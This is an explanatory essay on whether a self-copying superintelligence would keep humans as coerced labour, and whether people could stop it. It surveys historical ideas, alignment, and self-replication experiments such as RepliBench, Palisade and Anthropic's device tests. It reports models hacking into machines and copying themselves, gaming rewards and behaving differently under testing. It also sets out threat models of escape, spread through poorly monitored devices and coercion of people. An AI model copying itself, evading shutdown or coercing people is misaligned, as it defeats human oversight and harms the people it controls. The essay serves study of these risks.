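# Whether a self-reproducing superintelligence would keep humans as labour, and whether it could be controlled

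## The claim and the steps it depends on

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have long feared that a superintelligence able to copy itself would take charge of the world and keep humanity working for it. A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans at practically every cognitive task. Whether it would have any use for human labour is largely a question for economics, since a ruler has reason to keep workers only while their work justifies keeping them. Computer scientists ask whether such a system could copy itself, and whether people could correct it or switch it off. Historians of slavery and serfdom have studied when rulers found it worthwhile to force people to work.

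The mathematician I. J. Good gave an early definition of superintelligence in 1965, which Gray (2023) quotes in *The human era is ending*. Good's "ultra-intelligent machine" far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good wrote then that the survival of humanity depended on building such a machine early, but by 1998 he suspected that "survival" should read "extinction". People were writing about a third prospect, human servitude, a century before Good.

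### Butler's horses and dogs

The oldest clear statement of the claim is Samuel Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines* (1863), a letter published under the name Cellarius on 13 June in *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper. Butler, later a well-known novelist, was then farming sheep in New Zealand and had recently read Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. He observed that machines had advanced from the lever to the steamship *Great Eastern* far faster than any animal had evolved, and that engineers were giving them increasing power to regulate themselves. He concluded that people were creating their own successors and would one day be to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man".

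Butler expected the machines to be kind masters because they would depend on people. He thought people on the whole treat their horses, dogs, cattle and sheep well for the same reason. The machines would need people to feed them, repair them, make dead machines into new ones, and above all bring their young into the world. If humanity died out, the machines would be at least as badly off as the people of Great Britain would be if every other animal on the island died. But this complete dependence would last only until the machines developed "reproductive organs" of their own, which Butler thought people could hardly yet imagine. He did not say how the machines would treat people after that.

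The letter is partly a joke, and it ends with a call to destroy every machine at once. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a book chapter on nineteenth-century ideas about self-reproducing machines, notes that commentators still disagree over whether Butler meant to support Darwin or criticise him. In 1865 Butler published a rival view, in which machines are extensions of the human body rather than a competing species. These are reasons not to treat Butler as a forecaster, but he was right about the form of the argument, which is that good treatment follows from usefulness and that usefulness may end.

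Nine years later, Butler developed the argument in his novel *Erewhon* (1872). Three chapters, *The Book of the Machines*, present a treatise by a scholar of an imaginary country whose people have destroyed their machines. The scholar considers the objection that machines have no reproductive system and replies that this lack is "only apparent", because machines already make other machines with human help. He compares people to the humble bee, which red clover needs in order to reproduce, and points out that no one denies that clover reproduces. He adds that a machine need not produce an exact copy of itself to count as reproducing, and he compares a complicated machine to a city, with specialised "breeders" for each of its parts.

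A machine that reproduces in this sense has a reason to keep people, because it needs them, but it would lose that reason if it could reproduce without them. The scholar's opponents in the novel see no cause for worry so long as man remains "in any way profitable to the machines". *Babbage Meets Darwin* recounts that the narrator of George Eliot's 1879 chapter *Shadows of the Coming Race* imagines machines that supply, repair and reproduce themselves. The narrator foresees mass unemployment followed by human extinction, rather than humans being kept as labour.

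Scientists writing for the public came back to the question in 2026. The Oxford zoologist Tim Coulson wrote in *The European* that he feared AI "slowly domesticates us", according to extracts in Hohmann's newsletter piece *Oxford University professor predicts AI will 'enslave humanity like animals'*. The biophysicist Gregory Stock (2026), in *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!*, an extract from his book, replied in effect that AI doesn't need to enslave people who already serve it willingly.

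### Four outcomes that the word "slavery" runs together

Butler wrote of men "bound down as slaves" to tend machines, though the stokers and mechanics of his England worked for wages. Later writers have used "slaves" about as loosely. Four situations need separate names because life would be very different in each. The example for each is a town beside a large data centre that a superintelligence runs for its own purposes.

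- **Paid work.** The system offers the town's electricians a wage to maintain its substations. Those who dislike the terms stay at home, and they still eat.
- **Coerced labour.** The system cuts off food to the household of any electrician who stays at home. Slavery and serfdom are the familiar historical forms.
- **Being kept without work.** Robots maintain the substations. The system supplies the town with food and housing and asks for nothing in return.
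- **Displacement or death.** Robots maintain the substations, and the system covers the town's farmland with solar panels. The inhabitants leave or starve.

Paid work differs from coerced labour in what happens to a person who refuses. But if the system owned all the farmland for a thousand miles around, its job offer would be hard to distinguish from a threat. Butler's comparison covers two of the categories, since a carthorse is forced to work and a lapdog does no work.

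### What coerced labour would require

For people to end up as forced workers, six things have to be true together:

1. The system can multiply, so that it is more than a single installation which people could isolate.
2. It still needs people for something, or at least gains by having them.
3. Their work is worth more to it than the food, land and energy they use.
4. Force gets that work more cheaply than payment would.
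5. The system seeks control over people.
6. Nobody stops it.

If one of these fails, people do not simply go free. Where they end up depends on which one fails.

If the system has robots for every job and gains nothing from human work, it has no reason to force people to work, and their survival depends on its other goals. It may support people in idleness if it values human lives, but if it is indifferent to them, they are occupying land and using power that it could put to other uses. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) regard this kind of harm, caused as a by-product of goals unrelated to people, as the most important concern. They quote the physicist Stephen Hawking's comparison with an engineer who floods an anthill to build a hydroelectric scheme, without any malice towards the ants.

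People might also remain useful but produce less than the system could get by using their resources another way. In an invented example, a worker's output is worth 10 units a day to the system, and the land that grows the worker's food would yield 12 units a day under solar panels. The system loses 2 units every day it keeps this worker. The worker already gets the least food a person can live on, so force could not reduce the ration and would help only if it raised output by more than a fifth. Otherwise, a system that aimed only to maximise output would take the land rather than enslave the worker.

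People would fare better if their work were worth the cost of keeping them alive but force were a poor way to get it. Guards cost money, and frightened workers may hide what they know or break things. A system would hire people if paying them were cheaper than forcing them, perhaps at a subsistence wage, which just covers what a worker needs to stay alive and working. Their lives could be hard, but they could refuse a particular job without being punished.

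The system's ability to multiply works both for and against the claim. In the weaker form, software copying, an AI system gets another working instance of itself to run on a computer. This makes the system more powerful, but it still depends on people to make the chips and run the power stations. In a stronger form, physical self-sufficiency, AI systems and robots maintain and expand their own chips, power and factories. People could probably contain a system that could not copy itself at all, while a physically self-sufficient system would no longer have the strongest reason for keeping workers. Coerced labour is therefore most plausible in the period between these two stages, and nobody knows how long that period would last.

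### Alignment and loss of control

Whether a superintelligence would seek control over people is part of the alignment problem, which is the problem of making an AI system's goals and conduct accord with what people intend or value. Failure to do this is called misalignment, and Rendall and colleagues describe two ways it can happen. First, designers may specify the wrong objective, as the sorcerer's apprentice did, and a system may follow that objective even if it recognises what they meant. Second, designers may use reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding behaviour its trainers want. The trainers see what the system does but mostly do not know why, and many different goals could produce the same good behaviour in training and very different behaviour afterwards.

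A well-aligned system would not seize power for itself, but alignment does not settle whom it obeys. Rendall and colleagues expect states and their leaders to demand AI that serves their own interests rather than humanity's. A government with an obedient superintelligence could force its subjects to work, and the workers might notice little difference from forced labour under a superintelligence that had seized power. But because people would be in control, the remedy would be largely political.

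The condition that nobody stops the system corresponds to what researchers call loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al., 2026) defines this as a situation in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts this wording and bases its scheme for responding to such incidents on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible". The difference also matters here, because forced labour might eventually end if people could still defeat the system, even with terrible losses, but might be permanent if they could not.

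The definition specifies who has lost control, but not what happens to people afterwards. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* allows for cases that end in neither extinction nor catastrophe, and mentions dystopias and the complete marginalisation of humanity among the possible results. Any of the four outcomes in the town beside the data centre could follow a loss of control.

People can also lose control without any machine seeking it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines loss of control to include both people passively ceding it and AI systems, in pursuit of their own goals, actively undermining the measures meant to restrain them. The coerced-labour scenario needs something like the active route, at least when people try to refuse. Butler's account has elements of both routes. His machines would gain power because people find them useful,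 and by the time anyone objected it would be too late to destroy them. The mathematician Alan Turing later cited *Erewhon* when he raised the possibility of machines taking control, although in the novel they never do.

Coerced labour requires all six conditions at once, so it cannot be more likely than the least likely of them. If each had an 80 per cent chance of holding, given that the ones before it held, the chance of all six would be 0.8 to the sixth power, or about 26 per cent. If each had a 50 per cent chance, the result would be 1 in 64, or less than 2 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, since nobody has measured the real probabilities. The conditions also conflict, because a more capable system would find it easier to copy itself and evade its overseers but would probably need human labour less. A low probability of coerced labour would offer little reassurance, because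 the remaining probability includes extinction as well as safety.

### How capable AI systems are in late 2026

No superintelligence is known to exist, and Rendall and colleagues call it "only a theoretical possibility" for now. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. A few researchers maintain that AGI has already arrived, and many others expect it within a decade. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 experts gave an even chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Since then, estimates of when AGI will arrive have quickly moved earlier.

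AI systems already do a crucial part of the engineering of new AI systems, and Rendall and colleagues think this is arguably an early stage of AI improving itself. They also point to evidence that some systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward, including the August 2026 reports on AI agents from OpenAI hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The most advanced systems can frequently tell when someone is testing them and sometimes behave differently as a result, so any account of their abilities and aims is less certain than it looks.

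According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, today's systems have a limited ability to undermine human control and have used it in certain scenarios. Researchers have begun to track abilities that might come before a real loss of control, such as copying themselves without human help and resisting shutdown. All of this concerns software, whereas the server farms, chip plants and mines behind them still rely on the large human workforce that Stock describes.

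## What it takes for an AI system to reproduce itself

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann asked what a machine would need to build another machine like itself, and he solved two problems that had made this look impossible. The first was that machines seemed able to make only things simpler than themselves, as a car factory is far more complicated than a car. The second was that a machine working from a plan of itself seemed to need a plan that contained a plan of the plan, and so on for ever.

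His machine has three working parts and a tape. The constructor reads a description of any machine and builds that machine out of loose components. The copier duplicates a description without acting on it. The controller runs the other two in the right order, and the tape carries a description of all three. When the machine reproduces, the controller first has the constructor follow the tape to build a second constructor, copier and controller. It then has the copier duplicate the tape and puts the duplicate into the new machine. The new machine has everything the old one had, so it can reproduce in the same way.

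The machine avoids the endless regress by using the tape in two ways. The constructor carries out the instructions on it, while the copier copies the symbols without interpreting them, so the tape never has to describe itself. Biologists later found the same arrangement in living cells, which read their DNA to make proteins and copy it when they divide. The scheme also allows inheritance. If someone adds a description of another device to the tape, the machine's offspring will have that device and pass it on to their own.

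Self-reproduction also requires a supply of parts. Von Neumann first pictured his machine floating in a reservoir of components and picking out the ones it needed. In a later version he used a grid of cells, each in one of 29 states, and the machine grew by switching blank cells into working ones. Both versions take the parts for granted, and von Neumann admitted that this left out half of the problem, perhaps the more important half.

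### An AI system's description and its parts

For an AI system, the nearest thing to the tape is a file of numbers called weights. Today's leading systems are language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text, and this training sets the weights, which determine how a model responds to any input. An ordinary copy command does the copier's job by duplicating the file, and a program that loads the weights into a computer's memory does the constructor's job by producing a working model. The model itself can be the controller once someone connects it to software that lets it issue commands. The parts are computers, the electricity that runs them and the money that pays for both.

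Unlike von Neumann's tape, which described the whole machine, a file of weights contains no plan of the computer that runs it. A model may have learned a good deal about chip-making from its training text, but it would still need a factory to make the chips. In this respect it resembles a virus, which carries its own genes but relies on the cell it infects to make copies.

Copying software therefore leaves out the physical half of the problem, as von Neumann did, and only a physically self-sufficient system would solve that half. If the superintelligence in the data centre beside the town installed a second copy of itself in a data centre abroad, it would need human electricians at both sites.

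Popular accounts often fail to distinguish copying software from building machines. In *Machine Self-awareness*, a 2010 Scientific American article, the game designer Will Wright reasons that self-aware machines would replicate themselves and that this would lead to better machines made without people. Building those machines would require factories, which copying software does not provide.

### What software copying requires

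To copy itself across the internet, an AI system would have to get hold of its own weights, find a computer that can run them, pay for it or take it over, and keep the copy running when people tried to remove it.

The difficulty of the first step depends on the model. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone, including the model itself, can download them. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models on their own servers, so one of these models would have to move a very large file out of a guarded data centre. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, gives an estimate that some of the largest models have more than 5 trillion parameters (the individual numbers in the file). At two bytes per parameter, the file would be more than 10 terabytes.

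A model's size also affects where a copy can run. The largest models need a data centre, where their developers can watch them and shut them down, while small ones can run on much cheaper equipment. So far, the models that are easiest to run are also the least capable. This is an obstacle to a superintelligence copying itself freely, but it may not last, because small models have been improving quickly.

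A system that rents its computers needs money and must pass identity checks at banks and cloud companies. It could avoid paying by breaking into other people's machines, but then the owners would have a reason to look for it. Either way, the copy must persist through restarts, unpaid invoices and attempts to delete it. Safety researchers worry most about this stage, as Nolan explains, because developers cannot easily switch off copies they have not located.

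### The first claims and the first measurements

In December 2024 researchers at Fudan University announced that AI systems had crossed the "red line" of self-replication. They tested two open-weight models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba. According to BGR's *AI can now replicate itself*, Meta's model produced a separate working copy of itself in five of ten trials and Alibaba's in nine. In one scenario the model had to copy itself when it detected that a shutdown was coming. In another it had to make a copy that would make further copies. The models dealt with missing files and software conflicts without human help.

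The paper had not been peer reviewed, and there were substantial objections to it. The researchers had told the models to copy themselves, so the trials were no evidence that a model would do this unasked. They had also given the models the software tools they needed to act on a computer. Because the researchers supplied the processors, the trials did not test whether a model could obtain any. Five successes in ten trials are also compatible with a true success rate between about 19 and 81 per cent. The Fudan work showed that a model which already has its weights, a computer and suitable tools can follow an instruction to start a second copy. That was worth knowing in 2024, but it covers only the easiest part of self-reproduction.

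In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, introduced RepliBench. Its 20 tests measure the separate abilities an AI system would need to copy itself, such as buying computing power from a cloud company or passing a financial service's identity checks. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20, which cover obtaining weights and computing power, copying onto a new computer and staying there. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, but by the summer of 2025 two models were succeeding more than 60 per cent of the time.

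Those figures describe simplified versions of the tasks in a controlled setting, and the institute warns that a model which passes them might still fail at the real tasks. The leading models were best at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install themselves on a new machine and remain there. Completing every stage is harder than completing any one of them. If a system succeeded at each of four stages 60 per cent of the time, and its failures were independent, it would complete all four in about 13 per cent of attempts (0.6 to the fourth power). It could try again, but every failure would give somebody a chance to notice.

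The scores also do not measure whether AI systems are inclined to copy themselves. AISI counts copying as self-replication only if nobody has explicitly asked for it, and it had seen no such attempts while the scores rose from 5 to 60 per cent.

### Tests of the whole sequence in 2026

In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that AI systems could not yet combine the abilities needed for a loss of control, in sequence and over long periods, in real-world environments. Within three months, researchers had shown models carrying out such a sequence, though against weak defences.

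For *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, told models to break into computers on a controlled network and start a working copy of an AI model there. The Croatian news site tportal gives the success rates in *AI modeli sami provaljivali u računala i širili se bez ljudske pomoći*. A large open-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen series copied itself in 19 per cent of attempts, and a smaller Qwen model did so in 33 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 per cent of attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 33 per cent. A year earlier, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Anthropic's models had succeeded in 6 per cent of attempts and OpenAI's in none.

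The two highest-profile models, however, installed Qwen rather than themselves, because their own weights are not public. In von Neumann's terms, Claude was acting as a constructor with another machine's tape. This affects how far such a process could go, because the offspring would have to carry out the next round of copying with Qwen's abilities rather than Claude's.

If each copy makes *k* attempts to reproduce before somebody removes it, and a fraction *p* of attempts succeed, it leaves *k* × *p* new copies on average. The population grows only if that product is greater than one, so a copy needs at least four attempts at a 33 per cent success rate and at least six at 19 per cent. Palisade's experiment could not show how many attempts a copy would get on computers whose owners were watching, but it did show that copies can make further copies. After a single instruction, one Qwen model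 spread through four computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The last copy was still running when the researchers stopped the experiment.

Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, concluded that the world was rapidly approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive cybersecurity specialist who was not involved in the study, was much less alarmed. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, he compares the test environments to "soft jelly" because the researchers had planted the weaknesses that the models found. He would expect far less impressive results on a company network with even moderate monitoring. He also points out that ordinary malware has copied itself for decades, and that an intruder moving 100 gigabytes through a company's network at every step would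 be very easy to notice.

O'Reilly's point about size applies well to large models in offices but less well to small models in homes, where few people monitor their networks. A model with 8 billion parameters, at one byte each, takes up 8 gigabytes.

Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, studied this second case for Anthropic to find out whether a model could spread among cheap household devices, such as the boxes that connect televisions to the internet. In one test, a model with 9 billion parameters set up a running AI model on 8 of 9 types of hardware. In another, the researchers ran a 26-billion-parameter Google model by splitting it across 15 television boxes, each of which cost about $55 and had too little memory to hold the model alone. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't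 need data centers* gives its speed as 0.39 tokens per second. A token is usually a word or part of one, so a 100-word reply would take nearly six minutes.

The third test came closest to actual reproduction. The researchers set up eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices and started an AI agent on one of them, with instructions to spread to the rest. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other. No other open-weight model they tested completed the sequence without GLM-5.2's help. But GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte, so it ran on a separate server throughout and installed a model with 8 billion parameters on the devices instead of a copy of itself. Tom's Hardware concludes that Anthropic has not shown a small model copying itself across consumer devices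 unaided. This is correct, and Zhou and Freeman write that small models still make mistakes when they try to combine the steps.

Nolan reports a harsher criticism from Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ. The researchers' own software launched the AI programs, the programs had instructions to spread, and the target machines required no password. Kurtzer thinks the researchers designed the experiment to succeed, and that it still did not demonstrate what the headline claimed.

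The case for concern therefore depends on a forecast. Zhou and Freeman estimate that, at the historical rate of improvement, small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, and that small replicators could follow soon after. Even if they are right about the rate, small models would only have matched GLM-5.2 on a test without passwords. The notes that small models leave for later copies may matter more in the long run. Nolan reports that with such notes, success at the setup task rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as much as 84 per cent in later ones. The notes work like an addition to von Neumann's tape, since each generation inherits what earlier ones learned without anyone retraining the model.

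All these experiments began with a person's instruction. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* distinguishes the threat of people deliberately releasing a self-copying system from the threat of a system copying itself on its own initiative, which faces additional barriers. Models have tried to copy themselves in other controlled tests, but usually when something specific in the situation prompted them, and current systems may have no lasting motive to do so. Who starts the process makes little difference to whether copying is possible, or to how hard it would be to remove copies once they were running on machines that their makers could not find.

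### How fast copies could multiply

Suppose an AI system rents one computer, sells its services online and earns twice its rent each month. It pays for the first computer, rents a second and starts a copy of itself there. If every copy does the same, the number of copies doubles each month. Suppose also that the world has 10 million suitable computers for rent. These numbers are invented, and the table shows what follows from them.

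| Month | Copies | Share of the 10 million computers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | almost none |
| 12 | 4,096 | 0.04 per cent |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 10 per cent |
| 23 | 8,388,608 | 84 per cent |
| 24 | 10,000,000 | 100 per cent |

After a year the copies occupy about one computer in 2,400, and people might easily miss them. A year later they occupy every computer. In the final month more than 8 million copies have the money for another machine, but only 1.6 million machines remain. If there were a hundred times as many computers, the copies would fill them all less than seven months later.

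The doubling depends heavily on the assumed earnings. The number of copies grows each month by a factor of *w*/*r*, where *w* is what a copy earns and *r* is the rent. If earnings exceed the rent by 10 per cent, doubling takes a little over seven months, and if they fall below the rent, the number of copies shrinks. If people also find and delete a fraction *d* of the copies at the start of each month, before those copies have earned anything, the factor becomes (1 − *d*) × *w*/*r*. With earnings at twice the rent, people would have to delete half of all copies every month to hold the number steady.

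In practice, growth would slow before the copies had taken every computer. Millions of copies bidding for machines would drive up the rent, and millions selling similar services would drive down what each could earn. Growth would stop once a copy earned only enough to cover its rent, even if human customers were still using some of the machines.

After that, the population can grow only as fast as manufacturers add computers, and people still run the chip plants that limit this rate. If manufacturers increase the stock of computers by 2 per cent a month, the population takes 35 months to double instead of one.

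A system that broke into devices would avoid paying rent for hardware, but the supply of devices would still limit its spread. Zhou and Freeman expect a household replicator to double in days. If each doubling took three days, twenty doublings would produce more than a million copies in two months. Those copies would be very slow, and if each needed 15 television boxes, a million copies would occupy 15 million of them. The number of copies is therefore a poor guide to what a system could do. A thousand copies of a mediocre model can divide up a large job, but each is no cleverer than the original.

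### Copying and independence from people

A superintelligence would by definition do better at these tasks than the models that already complete them against weak defences. It would need more computing power than a television box, but it might find ways to run on less hardware or persuade people to give it more. So it is reasonable to accept that it could copy itself and that people would find it hard to remove every copy.

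The tests did not measure whether an AI system could reproduce itself without people. In all of them, from Fudan's to Anthropic's, the copies ran on computers that people had manufactured, using electricity that people supplied. None required a system to make a chip or repair a power line, so even a perfect score would have been no evidence that it could.

Making more copies of itself would not by itself end an AI system's dependence on human labour. Copies in different countries protect the system against the loss of any one data centre, but much less against a failure that affects all of them, such as a halt in the production of spare parts. More copies would also wear out more computers, so until robots could replace those machines, the system would need more human work as it multiplied.

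## What a self-copying system would still need people for

A superintelligence that could copy its software but not repair its hardware would have a practical reason to keep people alive. Hohmann reprints a report from the British newspaper the *Express* on an essay by Tim Coulson, the Oxford zoologist who fears that AI will domesticate humanity. Coulson argues that AI needs people to service its data centres and power supply and to build new machines, and that as long as it does, "it would be daft to wipe us out". He expects people to rely on AI for dull everyday tasks first. AI systems would then ask people to do the jobs the systems could not do, and the requests would gradually become orders.

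The Mercatus Center's *The Big AI Risk We're Not Talking About* makes a similar argument and also considers the damage a war would do. The system would need repairs because parts such as cooling fans break. If people learned that it meant to exterminate them, millions would destroy computers, networks and robots, or retreat to mountains and islands and fight from there for generations. The paper argues that a superintelligence would foresee this and choose to be a "cruel optimizer" of people instead of destroying them.

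Both arguments give a system a reason not to kill everyone, at least for now, but neither shows that it would force people to work. The people who service data centres today do it for wages, and a system with money could keep paying them. The need for repairs gives a system no reason to care about anyone who neither does the work nor supports those who do, so the protection it offers depends on how many workers the system would need and for how long.

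### People as a source of power

Simple arithmetic rules out Coulson's further suggestion that AI might force people onto treadmills, rowing machines and exercise bikes to generate electricity for data centres. He compares this to *The Matrix*, a film in which machines draw their power from human bodies.

A fit person can produce about 100 watts on an exercise bike for long periods, or 0.8 kilowatt-hours (kWh) in eight hours. An ordinary day's food, about 2,500 kilocalories, contains 2.9 kWh, so at most 28 per cent of its energy would reach the grid. The real figure would be lower because someone who pedalled all day would have to eat much more. A power station that burned the same food and turned a third of the heat into electricity would produce nearly 1 kWh.

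Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimated in September 2026 that the largest operating AI data centre, Colossus 2, had a capacity of about 946 megawatts. Powering it by human muscle would take about 9.5 million people pedalling at once, or 28 million working in three shifts. Those 28 million people would eat food containing about 82 million kWh of energy a day and generate less than 23 million kWh of electricity.

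Crops typically turn less than 1 per cent of the sunlight that falls on them into food, whereas a commercial solar panel turns about 20 per cent into electricity. A system short of energy would get far more by covering farmland with panels than by using it to feed people pedalling generators. The people who lived on that land would probably be displaced.

### The work behind a data centre

Maintenance and construction are a much better reason for keeping people. Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debate how long AI will depend on people for this work in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* Cotra works at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Lee writes about technology for the newsletter *Understanding AI*. Cotra had proposed a test of physical self-sufficiency in a January 2026 essay. The test is whether AI systems could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every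 human suddenly died.

To pass, they would first have to keep the existing equipment going, which means repairing and eventually replacing power lines, chips and buildings. They could add some copies by making their software more efficient, but in the end they would need more hardware. Cotra lists the work this would involve:

- mining high-purity quartz, which comes from a few specialised mines
- turning the quartz into silicon wafers
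- etching the wafers into chips with lithography machines, which print circuits using light
- constructing giant buildings to hold the chips
- building new sources of power.

Lee adds less obvious jobs, such as logging, climbing telephone poles to replace cables, and moving through crawl spaces to connect them.

Machines already do much of this work where it is repetitive. Lee assumes that they handle most routine tasks in chip plants, where people are still needed to fix the machines. Elsewhere, a simple robot can often do 90 per cent of a job if somebody sets a box of parts beside it, which is cheaper than buying a humanoid robot that can fetch the box. Manufacturers make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, but Cotra agrees that they are not very useful yet. *Robotics Levels of Autonomy*, a survey by the research firm SemiAnalysis, placed general-purpose robots in early production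 work and in pilot schemes for low-skill jobs. In late 2026, no chain of mines, chip plants and power stations runs without people.

Cotra and Lee disagree about what is holding robots back. Cotra thinks it is mainly their control software, as it was with self-driving cars. Lee gives more weight to their bodies. Human hands have many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick something up without crushing it. A prototype robot may run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades. The disagreement matters because a superintelligence could probably write better control software very quickly, but it could not give existing robots better hands, and it would need factories to make new robots.

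A self-copying system may also need people for knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears and leaves behind the machines and textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the plants, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know things like which settings stop a particular machine from failing. Cotra replies that companies will train AI systems on this knowledge because it is profitable, and that very capable systems could work out the rest by trial and error. If Lee is right, experienced technicians would be the workers hardest to replace, and a system would have to obtain their knowledge as well as their labour.

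### How many people, and for how long

Cotra asks Lee to consider an easier test, in which a thousand unskilled people keep a population of AI systems going. They wear cameras and earpieces, and an AI system tells them what to do. Lee accepts that AI could run a society this way a decade or more before robots could replace the workers, although he hopes people would refuse to live like that. But he says a thousand people would be too few, and suggests tens of millions, because the tasks that robots cannot finish are spread all over the world. If a mine in Chile needs a person for the last 1 per cent of the work, somebody has to be at that mine.

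Even Lee's figure of fifty million workers is only about 0.6 per cent of the world's population. Those workers would need farmers, doctors and teachers, and most would have families, but with nine other people for every worker the total would be only 500 million, or about 6 per cent. Coulson's argument implies protection for "humanity" only if the system needs nearly everyone, and neither Cotra nor Lee thinks it would.

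A system might also stop needing people before robots could do everything. After taking control, it could use its existing chips for years, and would only need to be confident of having a chip plant before they wore out. Power stations might run for some time on stored fuel, and for longer if nobody else was using electricity. With a data centre, a power station, a robot factory and a few dozen capable robots, the system might judge that it could build the rest in time. That would be risky, but so would keeping people if they might switch the system off or build a rival.

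Cotra writes that AI systems that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would be "taking themselves down with us". This is true if they never became self-sufficient, but their existing equipment would give them some time to get there. She also thinks AI systems might manipulate or coerce people into building what the systems need to become independent, and could plausibly control the world while still relying on people for key physical tasks.

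### AI agents that hire people

A system that can pay for physical work can get it done without robots or force. In the spring of 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in real businesses, had the model Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose the stock, set prices, answered customers and sent restocking requests to Andon Labs, whose employees filled the shelves. Claude was therefore directing people it did not legally employ.

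The workers did their jobs, but Claude managed the shop badly. It sold metal cubes for less than they had cost, told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist, and once promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blazer. The shop lost money. In January 2026, Cotra still gave running a profitable vending machine as an example of useful mental work that Claude Opus 4.5, then one of the strongest models, could not do.

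RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, applies the same idea to strangers by letting AI agents book them for errands. No country's law treats an AI system as a person who can employ anyone, so a human or a company has to be legally responsible for each booking. In both cases the workers were paid and could refuse, which suggests that a system with money could get a good deal of physical help long before it could punish anyone for refusing.

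### From AI-directed workers to robots that build robots

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to automate mental work before physical work. In the first of the three stages they describe, many people do manual jobs under the direction of AI systems, because their mental work is no longer needed. In the second, robots take over the physical work, including making more robots. In the third, very small machines build things much faster than large ones can.

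Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the first stage could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. They expect the average worker to become about twice as productive when directed by AI, which would bring everyone close to the level of the best workers. Better management might triple the output of firms, and moving office workers and subsistence farmers into industry might double the number of manual workers. Multiplying the three factors gives 12, which they treat as roughly 10.

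Critics dispute two of these figures. The doubling in productivity rests on studies of mostly manual jobs, in which workers far above average produce 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as the average worker. A commenter on the essay quotes David Manheim's objection on Twitter that the estimate assumes a bell curve, and that the gain would be much bigger if a few workers were many times better than the rest. Benjamin Todd replied to Manheim that output in such jobs usually does follow a bell curve. Another commenter doubts that the manual workforce could double quickly, because many office workers would rather live on unemployment pay than take manual jobs.

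That last objection bears on coerced labour. If the tenfold increase depends on office workers taking jobs they do not want, a system or a government in a hurry could offer higher wages or stop unemployment pay. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge in a footnote that higher productivity might come with a loss of freedom. In the podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian regimes might have an advantage during this kind of industrial growth.

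One sceptical reader asks why a superintelligence would keep people when it could take over an old factory and adapt some drones. Part of the answer, based on Lee's observations, is that the factory's machinery was built for people to load and repair, and drones have no hands. But the reader is right that a system would look for ways around these tasks, and it might redesign the factory instead of finding workers for it. *Toward deep automation* also criticises the usual picture of this future, in which humanoid robots simply replace factory workers. Machines can make more machines without large numbers of robots, so counting humanoids may be a poor way to judge how close industry is to doing without people.

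### How fast robots could replace the workers

The second stage begins when robots can do every job involved in making robots. Davidson and Hadshar estimate how fast the number of robots would then grow by comparing what factories produce with what they cost. In 2022 American manufacturers added about 48 cents of value for every dollar of buildings and machinery they used. If they had produced only more buildings and machinery, the stock would have doubled in about two years. Better control by AI might shorten this to a year or less. Davidson and Hadshar treat the result as very rough, and elsewhere in the essay they estimate that the first doublings would take a few years each.

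Growth would then speed up, because manufacturers usually find cheaper ways to make a product as they make more of it. Based on other industries, Davidson and Hadshar guess that the number of robots would double between one and five times before the pace of growth doubled. If the first doubling takes *T* years and the pace doubles after every *D* doublings, the first *D* doublings take *D* × *T* years, the next *D* take half as long, and so on. As long as robots don't run short of energy or materials, the total time approaches 2 × *D* × *T* years but never exceeds it.

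Manufacturers had made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots by 2025. The table applies this formula to the ten doublings that would turn 100,000 into about 100 million.

| Doublings before the pace of growth doubles | Years needed if the first doubling takes 1 year | Years needed if the first doubling takes 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 5.4 | 16.1 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 22.5 |

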